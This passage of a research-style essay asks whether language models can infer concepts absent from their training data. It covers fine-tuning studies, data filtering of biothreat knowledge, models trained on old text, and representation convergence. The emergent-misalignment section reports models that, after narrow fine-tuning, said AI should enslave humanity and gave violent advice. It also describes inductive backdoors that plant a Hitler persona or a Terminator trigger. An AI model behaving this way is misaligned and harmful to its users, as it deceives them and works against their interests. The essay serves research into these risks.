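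In two cases, a capable fine-tuned model also failed to infer an answer that its training data determined, which matters for the strong claim. When the researchers fine-tuned every layer instead of one, Gemma showed almost no out-of-context reasoning about cities or functions, probably because it fitted the training examples too closely. In another task, they trained it to take risks only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. It learned to do this almost perfectly but could not report that it had such a trigger.

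### Facts that follow from nothing else

A model that already has the concepts might still be unable to work out how they go together. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, studied one such case, the pairing of terms with code numbers in the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of what genes do and where in the cell they do it. The code for "nucleus" is GO:0005634 and the code for "mitochondrion" is GO:0005739. A biologist who understood both terms perfectly could not derive either code from what the terms mean.

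Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, on 400 terms and their codes, then tested it on withheld terms. Before fine-tuning, the model had got 379 of the withheld terms wrong. Over 20 passes through the training data, it gave the correct code at least once for 22 of those 379, or 5.8 per cent.

Before the fine-tuning, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi asked the model for each code 50 times, with some randomness in its answers. If at least one answer was right, they counted the model as having latent knowledge of that code. It had latent knowledge of only about 40 of the 379, but the successes were concentrated among these. At any given stage, a term was about 14 times as likely to become correct if the model had latent knowledge of its code, although the estimate is rough (the data are compatible with anything from 4 to 43 times). They don't say exactly how many of the 22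 belonged to each group, but they describe the successes without latent knowledge as negligible.

Most of these successes therefore look like recall. The model's original training data probably included biomedical papers containing the codes, and fine-tuning on similar pairs strengthened a weak memory enough to produce the right answer. Some successes may have been accidents, since the researchers counted a term even if the model got it right after only one of the 20 passes. Fine-tuning also introduced errors: of 43 codes the model had gotten right at the start, it got 24 wrong at some point during training.

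In Treutlein and colleagues' experiment, the distances to other cities determine where Paris is, whereas the codes of other terms don't determine the code for "nucleus". The study is good evidence that knowing a field doesn't give a model the arbitrary facts in it. It is no evidence against inferences that a regularity does support, because the codes had hardly any regularity.

### True and false inferences from the same cause

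A regularity in the training data may not hold in the world. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, tested whether models treat such regularities differently from real ones. They invented a list of people and fine-tuned five models with published weights, among them Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The training data gave every person's city, but the language of only one person in five. Everyone in Paris whose language appeared spoke French. The researchers then asked the models what language the others spoke.

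In other versions they replaced this link with ones that don't exist in the real world. For example, people from the same country all used the same programming language, or people with the same profession all had the same favourite colour. In one version they kept the cities and languages but shuffled the pairings, so that people in Paris might speak Japanese.

To score each model, the researchers ranked the five facts and five possible conclusions by the probability the model gave them, and recorded the rank of the answer that fitted the training pattern, with 0 as the top. A random order would put that answer at 4.5 on average, and a model that ranked the five languages first but in random order would average 2. For the real link between cities and languages, all five models averaged between 0 and 0.13. Of the 20 results for invented links, 17 were better than 2 and several were close to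 0. The worst was 4.55, for one model with the shuffled languages, presumably because what it had already learned about real cities interfered. The models often extended an invented link to everyone else after training on only about four people who showed it.

Huang and colleagues explain this by mathematically analysing a very simple transformer. They show that when ordinary training adjusts two of the network's matrices separately, it favours solutions where the product of the two has a small nuclear norm. The nuclear norm measures the size of a table of numbers, and is small when a few simple patterns account for the whole table. In a small example, the table has a 1 wherever a statement is true of a person and a blank for the unknown entry.

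| | lives in Paris | speaks French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | ? |

If the missing entry is 0, the nuclear norm of the table is √5, or about 2.24. If it is 1, the two rows are identical and the norm falls to 2, its minimum. A learner that minimises the nuclear norm will therefore infer that Raul speaks French. A learner that minimises the sum of the squared entries will put 0 there and infer nothing. Both answers fit the known entries for Alice and Raul, so the inference comes from an inductive bias towards a kind of simplicity.

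If we replace "speaks French" with "programs in Java", the numbers stay the same, so the learner infers that Raul programs in Java. The calculation doesn't depend on whether living somewhere could cause the second fact. When Huang and colleagues merged the two matrices into one, the simple network could no longer make either inference, though it could still represent the same solutions.

This is the best evidence in this area that an inference can be hard to avoid and still be false. "False" here means false of the real world. In the training data, everyone from the country in question whose programming language appeared did use Java, and a person who knew only those data might well have guessed that Raul did too. Michigan students did something similar when they concluded from one imaginary tribesman that his whole tribe had brown skin. But a person can ask whether there is any reason for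 the link. Before fine-tuning, the models had been trained on enough text to learn that living in a country doesn't determine which programming language someone uses, but fine-tuning on a few examples usually overrode this.

The experiment included no attempt to prevent the inference. According to the theory, whether it occurs depends on the share of people for whom both facts appear in the training data. A developer could therefore prevent it by removing those pairs of facts, but would have to know which link to look for and would lose the true inference about French in the same way.

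### When narrow training changes everything else

Developers usually fine-tune a model to change one kind of behaviour and hope the rest stays the same. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, found that fine-tuning a model this way can also make its other behaviour much worse. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with code that had security flaws, without mentioning the flaws. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80 per cent of the time.

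The fine-tuned model also gave disturbing answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. When asked for its philosophical views, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave harmful or violent advice. On a selected set of such questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were disturbing, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The researchers call the effect emergent misalignment and first reported it in a February 2025 preprint. According to the abstract, as quoted by Willison (2025), the effect appeared in a range of models and was strongest in GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

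In the most informative control, users deliberately asked for insecure code, and the effect did not appear, according to a referee's summary in the journal's *Peer Review File*. A person might ask for such code to teach a class about security, and a helpful assistant would then supply it. So insecure code alone doesn't make a model malicious. The effect seems to depend on what the answers imply about whoever gives them. An assistant that gives flawed code to someone who wanted working code is either incompetent or malicious, and a malicious one would probably give bad advice on other subjects too.

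This makes the effect look like another case of out-of-context reasoning, in which the hidden fact is the assistant's character. Betley and colleagues are more cautious and say that many aspects are unresolved. According to Nature Asia's English summary, they suggest that training a model to behave badly in one task reinforces that type of behaviour elsewhere, but how it spreads remains unclear. About four in five answers to the chosen questions were still acceptable, so the training made the bad character more likely but not constant.

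Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues later produced the same effect with bad medical advice in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and found it in models with as few as half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared the internal activity of models before and after such training. They found a pattern that was most active on text by or about morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made an ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. The pattern existed before the model was trained on bad advice, which fits the account that fine-tuning steers a model towards a concept it already has.

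Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide further support in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. A fine-tuned model may give a badly misaligned answer to one question and a normal answer to the next. They found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. The training also shifted that activity in fairly similar directions for the training prompts and for unrelated questions.

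Zhang and colleagues also tried to teach a model a narrow task without causing broader misalignment, by changing the learning schedule. They found no good solution that fitted the training examples equally well and left the model better aligned in general. This comes closer than most experiments to the evidence the strong claim needs, because the researchers tried to prevent a generalisation and failed. But they varied only the learning schedule, and tested one narrow task. Betley and colleagues prevented the effect by changing what the user asked for, and the team at OpenAI largely reversed it by fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples. So developers can easily cause this generalisation by accident, but stopping it is much easier once they know about it.

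The change need not involve bad behaviour. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Jan Betley, Jorio Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. In other conversations, the model then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and named the electrical telegraph as an important recent invention. The training examples were all about birds, but a nineteenth-century speaker explains them better than a modern speaker who uses outdated bird names.

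They also wrote 90 questions and answers about a person's life and tastes that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each answer was harmless and fitted many other people. After training on them, the model took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. The experiment has the same design as the one with coded cities, but uses facts about a life instead of distances. This is a serious problem for filtering training data, because every example would pass a filter that examines them one at a time.

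In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on the benevolent aims of the robot in the film *Terminator 2*. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous aims of the robot in the first film, which is set in that year. The fine-tuning examples showed only benevolent aims, so nobody could have predicted the change from them without knowing the films.

None of these behaviours required a concept the models had never observed. Their original training had already covered malicious advisers, telegraphs, Hitler and the *Terminator* films, and a small amount of fine-tuning changed which of these they drew on. They inferred which familiar character or period would account for the examples. A model whose training had never mentioned Hitler could not have recognised him in the 90 answers, though it might still have inferred roughly what kind of person would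 give them. To test this, researchers would have to keep mentions of Hitler out of the original training data too.

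## Language models trained without a subject or an era

A program can delete every document in a training set that names Hitler, but an idea from physics is harder to remove because other ideas contain pieces of it. In a forum discussion of his essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen suggested training a language model on text that may discuss momentum and rotation but never mentions angular momentum. He would be surprised and impressed if the model could then answer questions about angular momentum after a few examples and some time to think. He would be much less impressed if it noticed that everything on a list was red and smaller than a microwave, since that only combines familiar ideas.

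### Everything except angular momentum

Suppose a ball on a string moves in a circle with a radius of 1 metre at 2 metres per second. If someone pulls the string in through a hole at the centre until the ball is half a metre away, its speed rises to 4 metres per second. Its momentum has doubled and its energy of motion has quadrupled, but distance multiplied by speed is still 2. Angular momentum is this product multiplied by the ball's mass. The general definition is

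*L* = *r* × *p*,

where *r* is the ball's position relative to the centre, *p* is its momentum, and × is the cross product, which ignores any motion directly towards or away from the centre. The rate at which *L* changes is

d*L*/d*t* = *v* × *p* + *r* × *F*,

where *v* is the velocity and *F* is the force. The first term is zero because velocity and momentum point in the same direction. The second is zero because the string pulls straight towards the centre. A learner who knows Newton's laws and the cross product can therefore define angular momentum and prove in one line that it stays constant here. In the terms used in this report, it is a definable concept.

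Another forum member, Nick Tarleton, expected a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, to manage this. If such a model were trained on text that never mentioned angular momentum and then given several problems involving the concept, he would be surprised if it didn't identify *r* × *p* as a recurring quantity. He thought further problems could lead it to use the sum of this quantity over several bodies, and perhaps its integral. He admitted that he had no real evidence for this. The model would also get a lot of help, because someone who already knows the concept would have to choose the problems. Adults gave similar help to the toddlers who learned the shape bias.

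Benson-Tilsen replied that this wouldn't surprise him much either, and that his example was less clear than he had thought. He wasn't sure whether an editor who removes angular momentum should also remove the cross product. Physicists studied angular momentum in detail well before anyone explicitly developed the cross product, so a model without the cross product would be closer to their position. He thinks most concepts are spread through intellectual history in this way.

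Part of the concept also appears in astronomy, in Kepler's second law, under which a line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The area swept out each second is *L*/2*m*, where *m* is the planet's mass, so the law means that a planet's angular momentum is constant, though it doesn't use the term. An editor who deletes Kepler's law as well still has to deal with gyroscopes, spinning skaters and the spin of electrons. The model may succeed because the editor left in text that nearly states the answer, or fail because the editor cut so much that it learned too little physics. The teacher who removed the number twelve faced the same difficulty.

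### Filtering out a dangerous subject

Researchers have tried removing text about subjects that developers would prefer models not to know. In *Deep Ignorance* (2026; preprint 2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing text about biological threats. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a shorter account by the research group that led the project, the filter used a list of about 6,000 terms typical of the subject. In the main phase of training, it removed every document containing at least two of these terms, which was 8.42 per cent of all documents. For a shorter final phase, a strong version of the filter removed 9.36 per cent. A weaker version, which used a second program to keep harmless documents that would otherwise have been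 removed, removed 4.96 per cent.

The researchers tested the models on about 1,200 multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but necessary for learning anything dangerous. The unfiltered model got about half of them right, compared with the quarter expected from guessing. The filtered models did no better than guessing when the test compared the probabilities they assigned to each answer without showing them the list of options. O'Brien and colleagues found no overall loss on tests of non-biology knowledge and everyday reasoning, although EleutherAI mentions a slight drop in general knowledge with the strong filter.

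The missing knowledge also didn't return when the filtered models trained further on unrelated Wikipedia articles. This fits Roger's prediction that an AI would find virology very hard to rediscover. But the models were fairly small and had to answer without reasoning step by step. The filter also removed whole documents, along with any clues they contained about the missing facts. So the experiment is good evidence that a developer can keep a small model from knowing such facts, but weaker evidence about what a much more capable model could infer.

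*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) measured how the effect changes with scale. The researchers removed medical knowledge, as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, by filtering out individual tokens and keeping the rest of each document. Over a roughly hundredfold range of training computation, the filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones on medicine as computation increased. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model did about as well on medicine as an unfiltered model trained with roughly one 7,000th of the computation.

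This gap grew with model size, which suggests that larger models were not getting much better at working out what the filter had removed, even though they could still read the text around the missing tokens. The filtered models may still have improved at medicine in absolute terms, since the figure compares them with models that had medical text to learn from. The trend doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, because their claim is only about AIs smart enough to be dangerous, and 1.8 billion parameters is very small by current standards.

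Filters also make mistakes, and a model may learn a subject from the text they miss. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (December 2025), Igor Shilov and colleagues tried to address this with selective gradient masking. During training, text labelled as belonging to the unwanted subject can adjust only a reserved group of parameters, which the researchers later delete. They removed one language from a small model trained on stories in two languages, and biology from a model of about 250 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. When some of the labels were wrong, masking gave a better trade-off than filtering between removing the unwanted subject and keeping the others. It tells us less about inference, because the rest of the network was trained alongside the part that stored biology. But it does suggest checking for text that the filter missed whenever a withheld subject seems to reappear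 in an experiment.

EleutherAI asks why filtering seems to work for biological threats but not for toxic language. One possible reason is that a model can learn from polite text everything an insult needs, which is ordinary words and some idea of what hurts people. It could then combine these into an insult it has never seen, whereas the details of a virus do not follow from anything in ordinary text. Filtering can also make a model harder to control. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* mentions the concern that a model may need to know about a subject to refuse requests about it. Earlier researchers found that training on less toxic text made models less toxic but also made it harder to teach them to respond well to toxic requests.

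A further objection is that a model can use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers on the removed subject. The filtered model did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the relevant abstract was in its prompt. This seriously weakens filtering as a safeguard, since many AI systems can now search for documents. EleutherAI sees a possible use for this ability, because a company could let a model consult a restricted database only when it is working for trusted users.

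The model could use the missing facts as soon as it read them, so it must already have had most of the concepts needed to understand them. The filter had mainly kept it from learning facts, and an experiment on new primitives would have to remove much more from the training data.

### Models trained on old text

Researchers can avoid deciding which documents belong to a concept by removing everything written after a certain date. Nobody in 1930 had described the structure of DNA, so text from before then can't mention it even in passing. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) described a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents.

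They measured how surprising the model found nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. The measure is

bits per byte = −log₂ *P*(text) ÷ length of the text in bytes,

where *P*(text) is the probability the model gives to the description, and a byte is usually one character. At 1.2 bits per byte, for example, a description of 100 characters takes 120 bits, so the model gave it a probability of one in 2¹²⁰. When the researchers averaged the scores by decade, surprise rose after the model's cutoff, most steeply for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

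Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found a similar pattern with TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on text from 1700 to 1913. They tested it on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, which run up to 2025. Recent events were no more surprising than older ones to Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model tested for comparison, so the rise in surprise for the historical models probably isn't just because descriptions of recent events are harder to predict.

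A model's surprise at an event is a poor measure of whether it can infer new concepts, partly because chance helps decide who wins an election or a battle. A model could also have inferred that aircraft would one day carry passengers across oceans and still assign a low probability to a sentence about a particular airline. Writing style also affects results. Luo and colleagues took a test about everyday scenes, such as cooking and fishing, and rewrote part of it in the prose of the 1800s. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36 to 40 per cent, while that of the modern model Qwen3-4B fell from 66 to 54 per cent. A model may therefore do poorly on a subject only because its training text did not prepare it for how people now write about that subject.

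Programming is a better test, because no programming languages like Python existed in 1930. Levine and colleagues gave models several random Python functions as examples in the prompt and asked them to write new ones. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct. The historical models did far worse than models of the same design trained on web text, which includes code, but improved slowly as they got larger. Every correct answer was either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples.

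In the best example, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the encoding function and changed the plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, since people have been writing about ciphers and subtraction for centuries. But in 100 attempts, a model could also produce a one-character change by chance, by copying an example and varying it slightly. Either way, the examples supplied the Python it needed, so the model did not infer programming from the world of 1930.

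The comparison with modern models also puts models trained on older text at a disadvantage. On standard tests, talkie did worse than a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of training computation. Leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference. Levine and colleagues suspect that much of the rest comes from errors in scanned text and a different mix of subjects. In a separate experiment, a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old books reached 30 per cent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. A historical model may therefore fail to reach a later idea because of transcription errors rather than missing concepts.

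Successes are hard to interpret because modern text gets into the training data. An earlier version of talkie, with 7 billion parameters, gave Franklin Roosevelt as the president in 1936 and listed laws he had signed. The larger version can give some facts about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Modern text can get in through introductions and footnotes added to old books, or through wrong dates in library catalogues. The researchers also used versions of Anthropic's Claude to judge talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it, and this made its behaviour more modern.

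Luo and colleagues tried to measure such leakage by asking models about 1,744 of their events. Under their strict criterion, a model had to give the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question. TypewriterLM met it for 6.2 per cent of events before its cutoff and 0.1 per cent of those after it. The researchers traced two leaked facts, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running periodicals. The library had catalogued each periodical under the year it began, so later volumes passed the filter.

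The low percentage after the cutoff is weak evidence against leakage. TypewriterLM could recall only about one in sixteen of the earlier events, so its training data could easily have included later events that it couldn't recall. The same test found no leakage in talkie under the strict criterion, although its makers had already found that it contained information about the Second World War. Showing that a historical model discovered something for itself would require a much more sensitive test.

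Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026. They estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT. A larger model would be a fairer test of inference, but it would probably memorise more of any modern text that got into its training data.

### A Victorian model's computer

In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) gave the names of modern inventions to a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on texts from 1800 to 1875. The model responded to "computer" by describing a right lung that was "enlarged and hypertrophied" and full of pus. It associated "airplane" with an air pump that was useless in the open air, and "internet" with the sea.

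Grigorian and Yaghoobian use "ontological repair" to mean that the model builds a meaning for an unfamiliar word from nineteenth-century ideas. They suggest that it went from "computer" to calculation, then to statistics, statistics about deaths, and finally diseased lungs, but they offer no evidence for the steps in between. The model may have continued a rare word with medical prose, which was common in its training data. "Computer" already meant a person who does calculations, and the model's answer did not reflect that meaning. The model may have connected "airplane" with "air pump" only because both begin with the same three letters. Flying machines were also conceivable in 1875, since William Henson had designed a steam-powered one in the 1840s.

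When Luo and colleagues tested a version of this model on historical events, it answered no questions correctly under their strict criterion, even about events before 1875. Its answer about computers is therefore more likely to reflect a weak model than the limits of Victorian thought. A name alone also gives hardly any evidence about the thing it names, so nobody in 1875 could have worked out what the internet was from the word "internet". A test of inference has to give the learner evidence that implies the new concept, or at least makes it a reasonable guess.

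### Whether a model could have found relativity

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a model trained only on what people knew up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. His colleague Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that current language models could not.

Zahavy argues that Einstein could not have deduced his starting assumptions, because deduction needs assumptions to begin with. Zahavy also thinks Einstein could not have found them by looking for patterns in data, because Newton's theory already fitted the data extremely well. The one known exception was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error left to reduce, and might also have explained the drift by adding Vulcan.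 The best-known confirmation of Einstein's theory, Arthur Eddington's measurement of starlight bending near the Sun, came years after Einstein formulated it.

That leaves abduction, by which Zahavy means inventing an explanation that nobody has yet put into words. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that he thinks language models cannot do this, though he accepts that they can pick the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does with a patient's symptoms. Einstein did it by imagining physical situations. In 1907 he realised that a person falling from a roof would not feel any gravity. Similarly, if a rocket accelerated a closed lift through empty space, everything the passenger let go of would seem to fall to the floor at the same rate, whatever it was made of. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally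 the same, which physicists call the equivalence principle. Zahavy believes that Einstein needed a memory of what falling and being pushed feel like, which a language model lacks. He suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they could act out such experiments.

Zahavy is much more optimistic about the rest of Einstein's work. He thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity given Einstein's physical assumptions. Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations by 1913 but dropped them because they wrongly believed that the equations disagreed with Newton's in weak gravity. Einstein took two more years to correct the mistake. Zahavy suggests that an AI could find such mistakes by systematically testing which assumptions are compatible.

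His claim that the data contained nothing to learn from seems too strong. In Newton's theory, an object's resistance to being pushed and the strength with which gravity pulls on it are two separate quantities. By Einstein's time, experiments had shown that they agree to about one part in a billion. Newton's theory makes no wrong prediction here, so there is no error to reduce, but it leaves this very precise agreement as a coincidence. A learner that prefers short descriptions therefore has some reason to look for a theory in which the two are the same quantity. Such a theory would shorten the description only slightly, because a Newtonian can just add the rule that the two are always equal.

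Zahavy considers a version of this objection and replies that general relativity looked simple only once it was complete, and that the mathematics got more complicated before it got simpler. A system looking for short descriptions might therefore have preferred to add Vulcan. This is a good argument that the theory was hard to find, but it doesn't show that the evidence available in 1911 failed to favour it. A learner with enough time might still find such a theory.

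Einstein could also work from a contradiction between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at any distance, and special relativity, which he published in 1905 and which does not allow any influence to travel faster than light. Zahavy agrees that an AI searching the literature might notice this conflict, but he thinks that choosing the right assumptions to resolve it is much harder.

It is less clear that choosing them requires a body. The evidence that it does is Einstein's own account of how he thought, which shows how one person reached the idea but not that there was no other way to reach it. Adults blind from birth reasoned about the colours of imaginary gems much as sighted people did. But they had other senses to build on, and a model trained only on text has none, so this only partly answers Zahavy.

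Hassabis's choice of year also causes a problem. Einstein included the equivalence principle in a review article that he wrote in 1907, and he returned to it in a paper in 1911. A model trained on physics journals up to 1911 could have read the very assumption that Zahavy considers out of reach. Deriving the theory from there would still be very impressive, but it would mostly test the part of the work that Zahavy already expects models to manage. A test of the leap itself would need a cutoff before 1907. (A model trained only on English might pass over these papers, because Einstein wrote them in German.)

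Michael Hla's GPT-1900, a model with about 3.3 billion parameters, was trained on text from before 1900, which predates quantum theory and relativity. Hla then gave it descriptions of the experimental results that led physicists to those theories. By his account, the model was too small to reason properly but had moments of insight. It once wrote that light is made up of definite quantities of energy, and it also suggested that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent.

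These answers are intriguing, but they may not show that the model discovered anything. Luo and colleagues report that Hla fine-tuned the model to follow instructions using answers freely written by a modern language model, and those answers may have introduced modern physics. Newton had proposed that light consists of particles, so the first answer may combine an old theory with the evidence in the prompt. Hla also knew which experiments would turn out to matter, whereas physicists in 1900 had to pick them out from a great many other results, most of which led nowhere.

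### New proofs and new concepts

Leakage is not a worry with unsolved problems in mathematics, because nobody has written down the answers. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the manuscripts include a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Another result concerns where the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers, cannot equal zero. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

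Mathematicians stated the Hodge conjecture long before this model existed, and they have been proving results since the 1890s about where the zeta function has no zeros. The model therefore did not have to invent the concepts in these statements. But a proof can need concepts that don't appear in the statement. For centuries, mathematicians looked for a general formula for solving fifth-degree equations, like the ones they had for lower degrees. Around 1830, Évariste Galois explained which equations can be solved by such a formula. To do this, he had to develop the idea of a group, which was not part of the original question.

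A Lean proof can show that a result is correct, but not whether it needed a new concept of this kind. Every definition in Lean builds on earlier ones, so anything a proof introduces is a definable concept, and most definitions in a long proof are only for convenience. Benson-Tilsen similarly points out that a short program could print thousands of definitions such as "a space in which every subset with property P also has property Q", and that some of them would probably be both new and useful. That wouldn't impress him much, but a model being the first to arrive at something like one of the standard notions of curvature would. He would think dangerous AI much closer if models were producing concepts as good as a human scientist's at a similar rate.

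By that standard, the results of 2026 are strong evidence that models can find new proofs, at least where Lean has confirmed them, but there is not yet much evidence on whether models can form new concepts. Goodman's test for predicates could help, since a useful definition is one that people keep using. If other mathematicians adopt a definition from these manuscripts for their own problems, as they did with Galois's groups, that would be good evidence that the model had formed a new concept. Mathematicians took decades to adopt groups, and these manuscripts only appeared on 6 October.

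## Whether separately trained systems form the same concepts

Researchers can compare the concepts that different systems have already formed, without waiting decades for mathematicians to adopt a model's definitions. If the world determines which concepts a learner forms, learners with different data and designs should form similar ones, as Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. One learner's concepts should then also show which concepts another lacks. If a developer removed a concept from a model's training data, the model would still have much of the information about where that concept belongs.

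### Matching two sets of distances

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which can be treated as a point in space. The individual numbers have no meaning outside that network, because another network could store the same arrangement of points rotated. Researchers therefore compare the distances between points, to see whether inputs that are close together in one network are also close together in another.

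Suppose a system that learned from text places four concepts at these distances from each other.

| | horse | cart | owl |
|---|---|---|---|
| cart | 9 | | |
| owl | 12 | 15 | |
| zebra | 5 | 14 | 13 |

A second system learned from photographs, none of which showed a zebra. It has three unnamed points, at distances of 9, 12 and 15 from each other. Horse, cart and owl are the only three concepts in the table with those distances, so the points can be named without labelling any photographs. The point where the sides of length 9 and 12 meet must be the horse, and its distances to the other two points show which is the cart and which is the owl.

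To locate the zebra, put the horse at (0, 0), the cart at (9, 0) and the owl at (0, 12). The zebra is 5 from the horse and 13 from the owl, so

*x*² + *y*² = 25 and *x*² + (*y* − 12)² = 169.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives *y* = 0, so *x* is 5 or −5. The zebra would be 4 away from the cart at (5, 0) and 14 away at (−5, 0). The distance in the table is 14, so the missing concept belongs at (−5, 0), close to the horse and on the opposite side from the cart.

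Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so it takes hundreds of known concepts to fix a position, and the distances in two systems never match exactly. The text system also had to know about zebras already. The example shows how one learner's concept could be passed to another, which is less than showing that the second would have found it alone. (Mendeleev had no second table to borrow from.)

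### Words, pictures and sounds

In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (2019), Roads and Love asked whether a child could in principle learn the names of things this way, without anyone pointing the things out. They used a method that puts things close together if they often occur together, and built one system from 840 billion tokens of web text, one from about nine million photographs, and one from about two million ten-second sound clips. They could then calculate, for any proposed matching of words to photographed objects, how well the similarities between the words agreed with the similarities between the objects.

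More accurate matchings gave better agreement, with a correlation of 0.99 for text and images and 0.92 when either was paired with sound. For text and images, the correlation rose sharply with the number of concepts, from 0.16 with ten to 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. A concept with many neighbours is easier to tell apart from the rest, so matching gets easier as the learner knows more concepts. Similarities identify a concept's neighbourhood more reliably than the concept itself. Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as a pear and an apple, reduced agreement by 0.16 per cent on average, while swapping concepts from different groups, such as a pear and a violin, reduced it by 1.31 per cent.

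Roads and Love tested whether the correct matching, which they already knew, scored well. They didn't solve the problem of finding it, which is hard because 300 concepts can be matched in more than 10⁶⁰⁰ ways. Their main image and sound systems also learned from lists of what each photograph or clip contained, and people had written or checked many of these lists. Agreement was still fairly high when Roads and Love used a network trained on the pixels of unlabelled photographs.

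### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) started the current debate by proposing that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. On this view, text and images are both shadows of the same world.

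Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that those able to solve more tasks were more alike. They then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they listed the ten other pictures that the vision model placed nearest to it and the ten other captions that the language model placed nearest to its caption. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Unrelated models would score about 0.01 and identical ones 1. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, which is fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

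They expect convergence partly because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, which is close to step 2 of the argument, and partly because large networks favour simple solutions. They also prove a result about an idealised world, which uses the quantity

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))].

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance. If thunder and lightning each occur in 1 per cent of moments, and both occur in 0.5 per cent, they occur together 50 times as often as chance predicts, and their PMI is the logarithm of 50. One common way of training a network makes the similarity of two embeddings equal to the PMI of the events they represent, apart from a constant. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, pictures and descriptions have the same PMIs, so a network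 trained on the pictures and another trained on the descriptions learn the same similarities.

The condition is very strong. Captions and pictures don't meet it, because one caption fits many pictures and, as Huh and colleagues accept, no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". The theorem also covers only events that both learners have observed. If an event is missing from both learners' data, they have no frequencies from which to learn its PMI.

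*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different systems share a structure of meanings, but criticises Huh and colleagues' use of *reality*. It objects that the probabilities of events in the world are not a representation, so representations can't converge to them. Huh and colleagues could reply that networks converge on an accurate description of those probabilities. That seems a reasonable revision, but it makes the claim harder to test, since nobody has such a description to compare the networks with.

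Huh and colleagues' most concrete case is colour. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that language models trained only on text place colour words at distances similar to those people perceive between the colours, and that larger models match people more closely. Huh and colleagues reproduced this. They also mapped colours by how often they occur together in small photographs, and the map roughly matched the one from text. As with blind adults, a model could learn from indirect evidence which colours are alike. But the text had described these colours many times, so the result doesn't show whether a model could work out a colour that no one had mentioned.

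### How fine the agreement is

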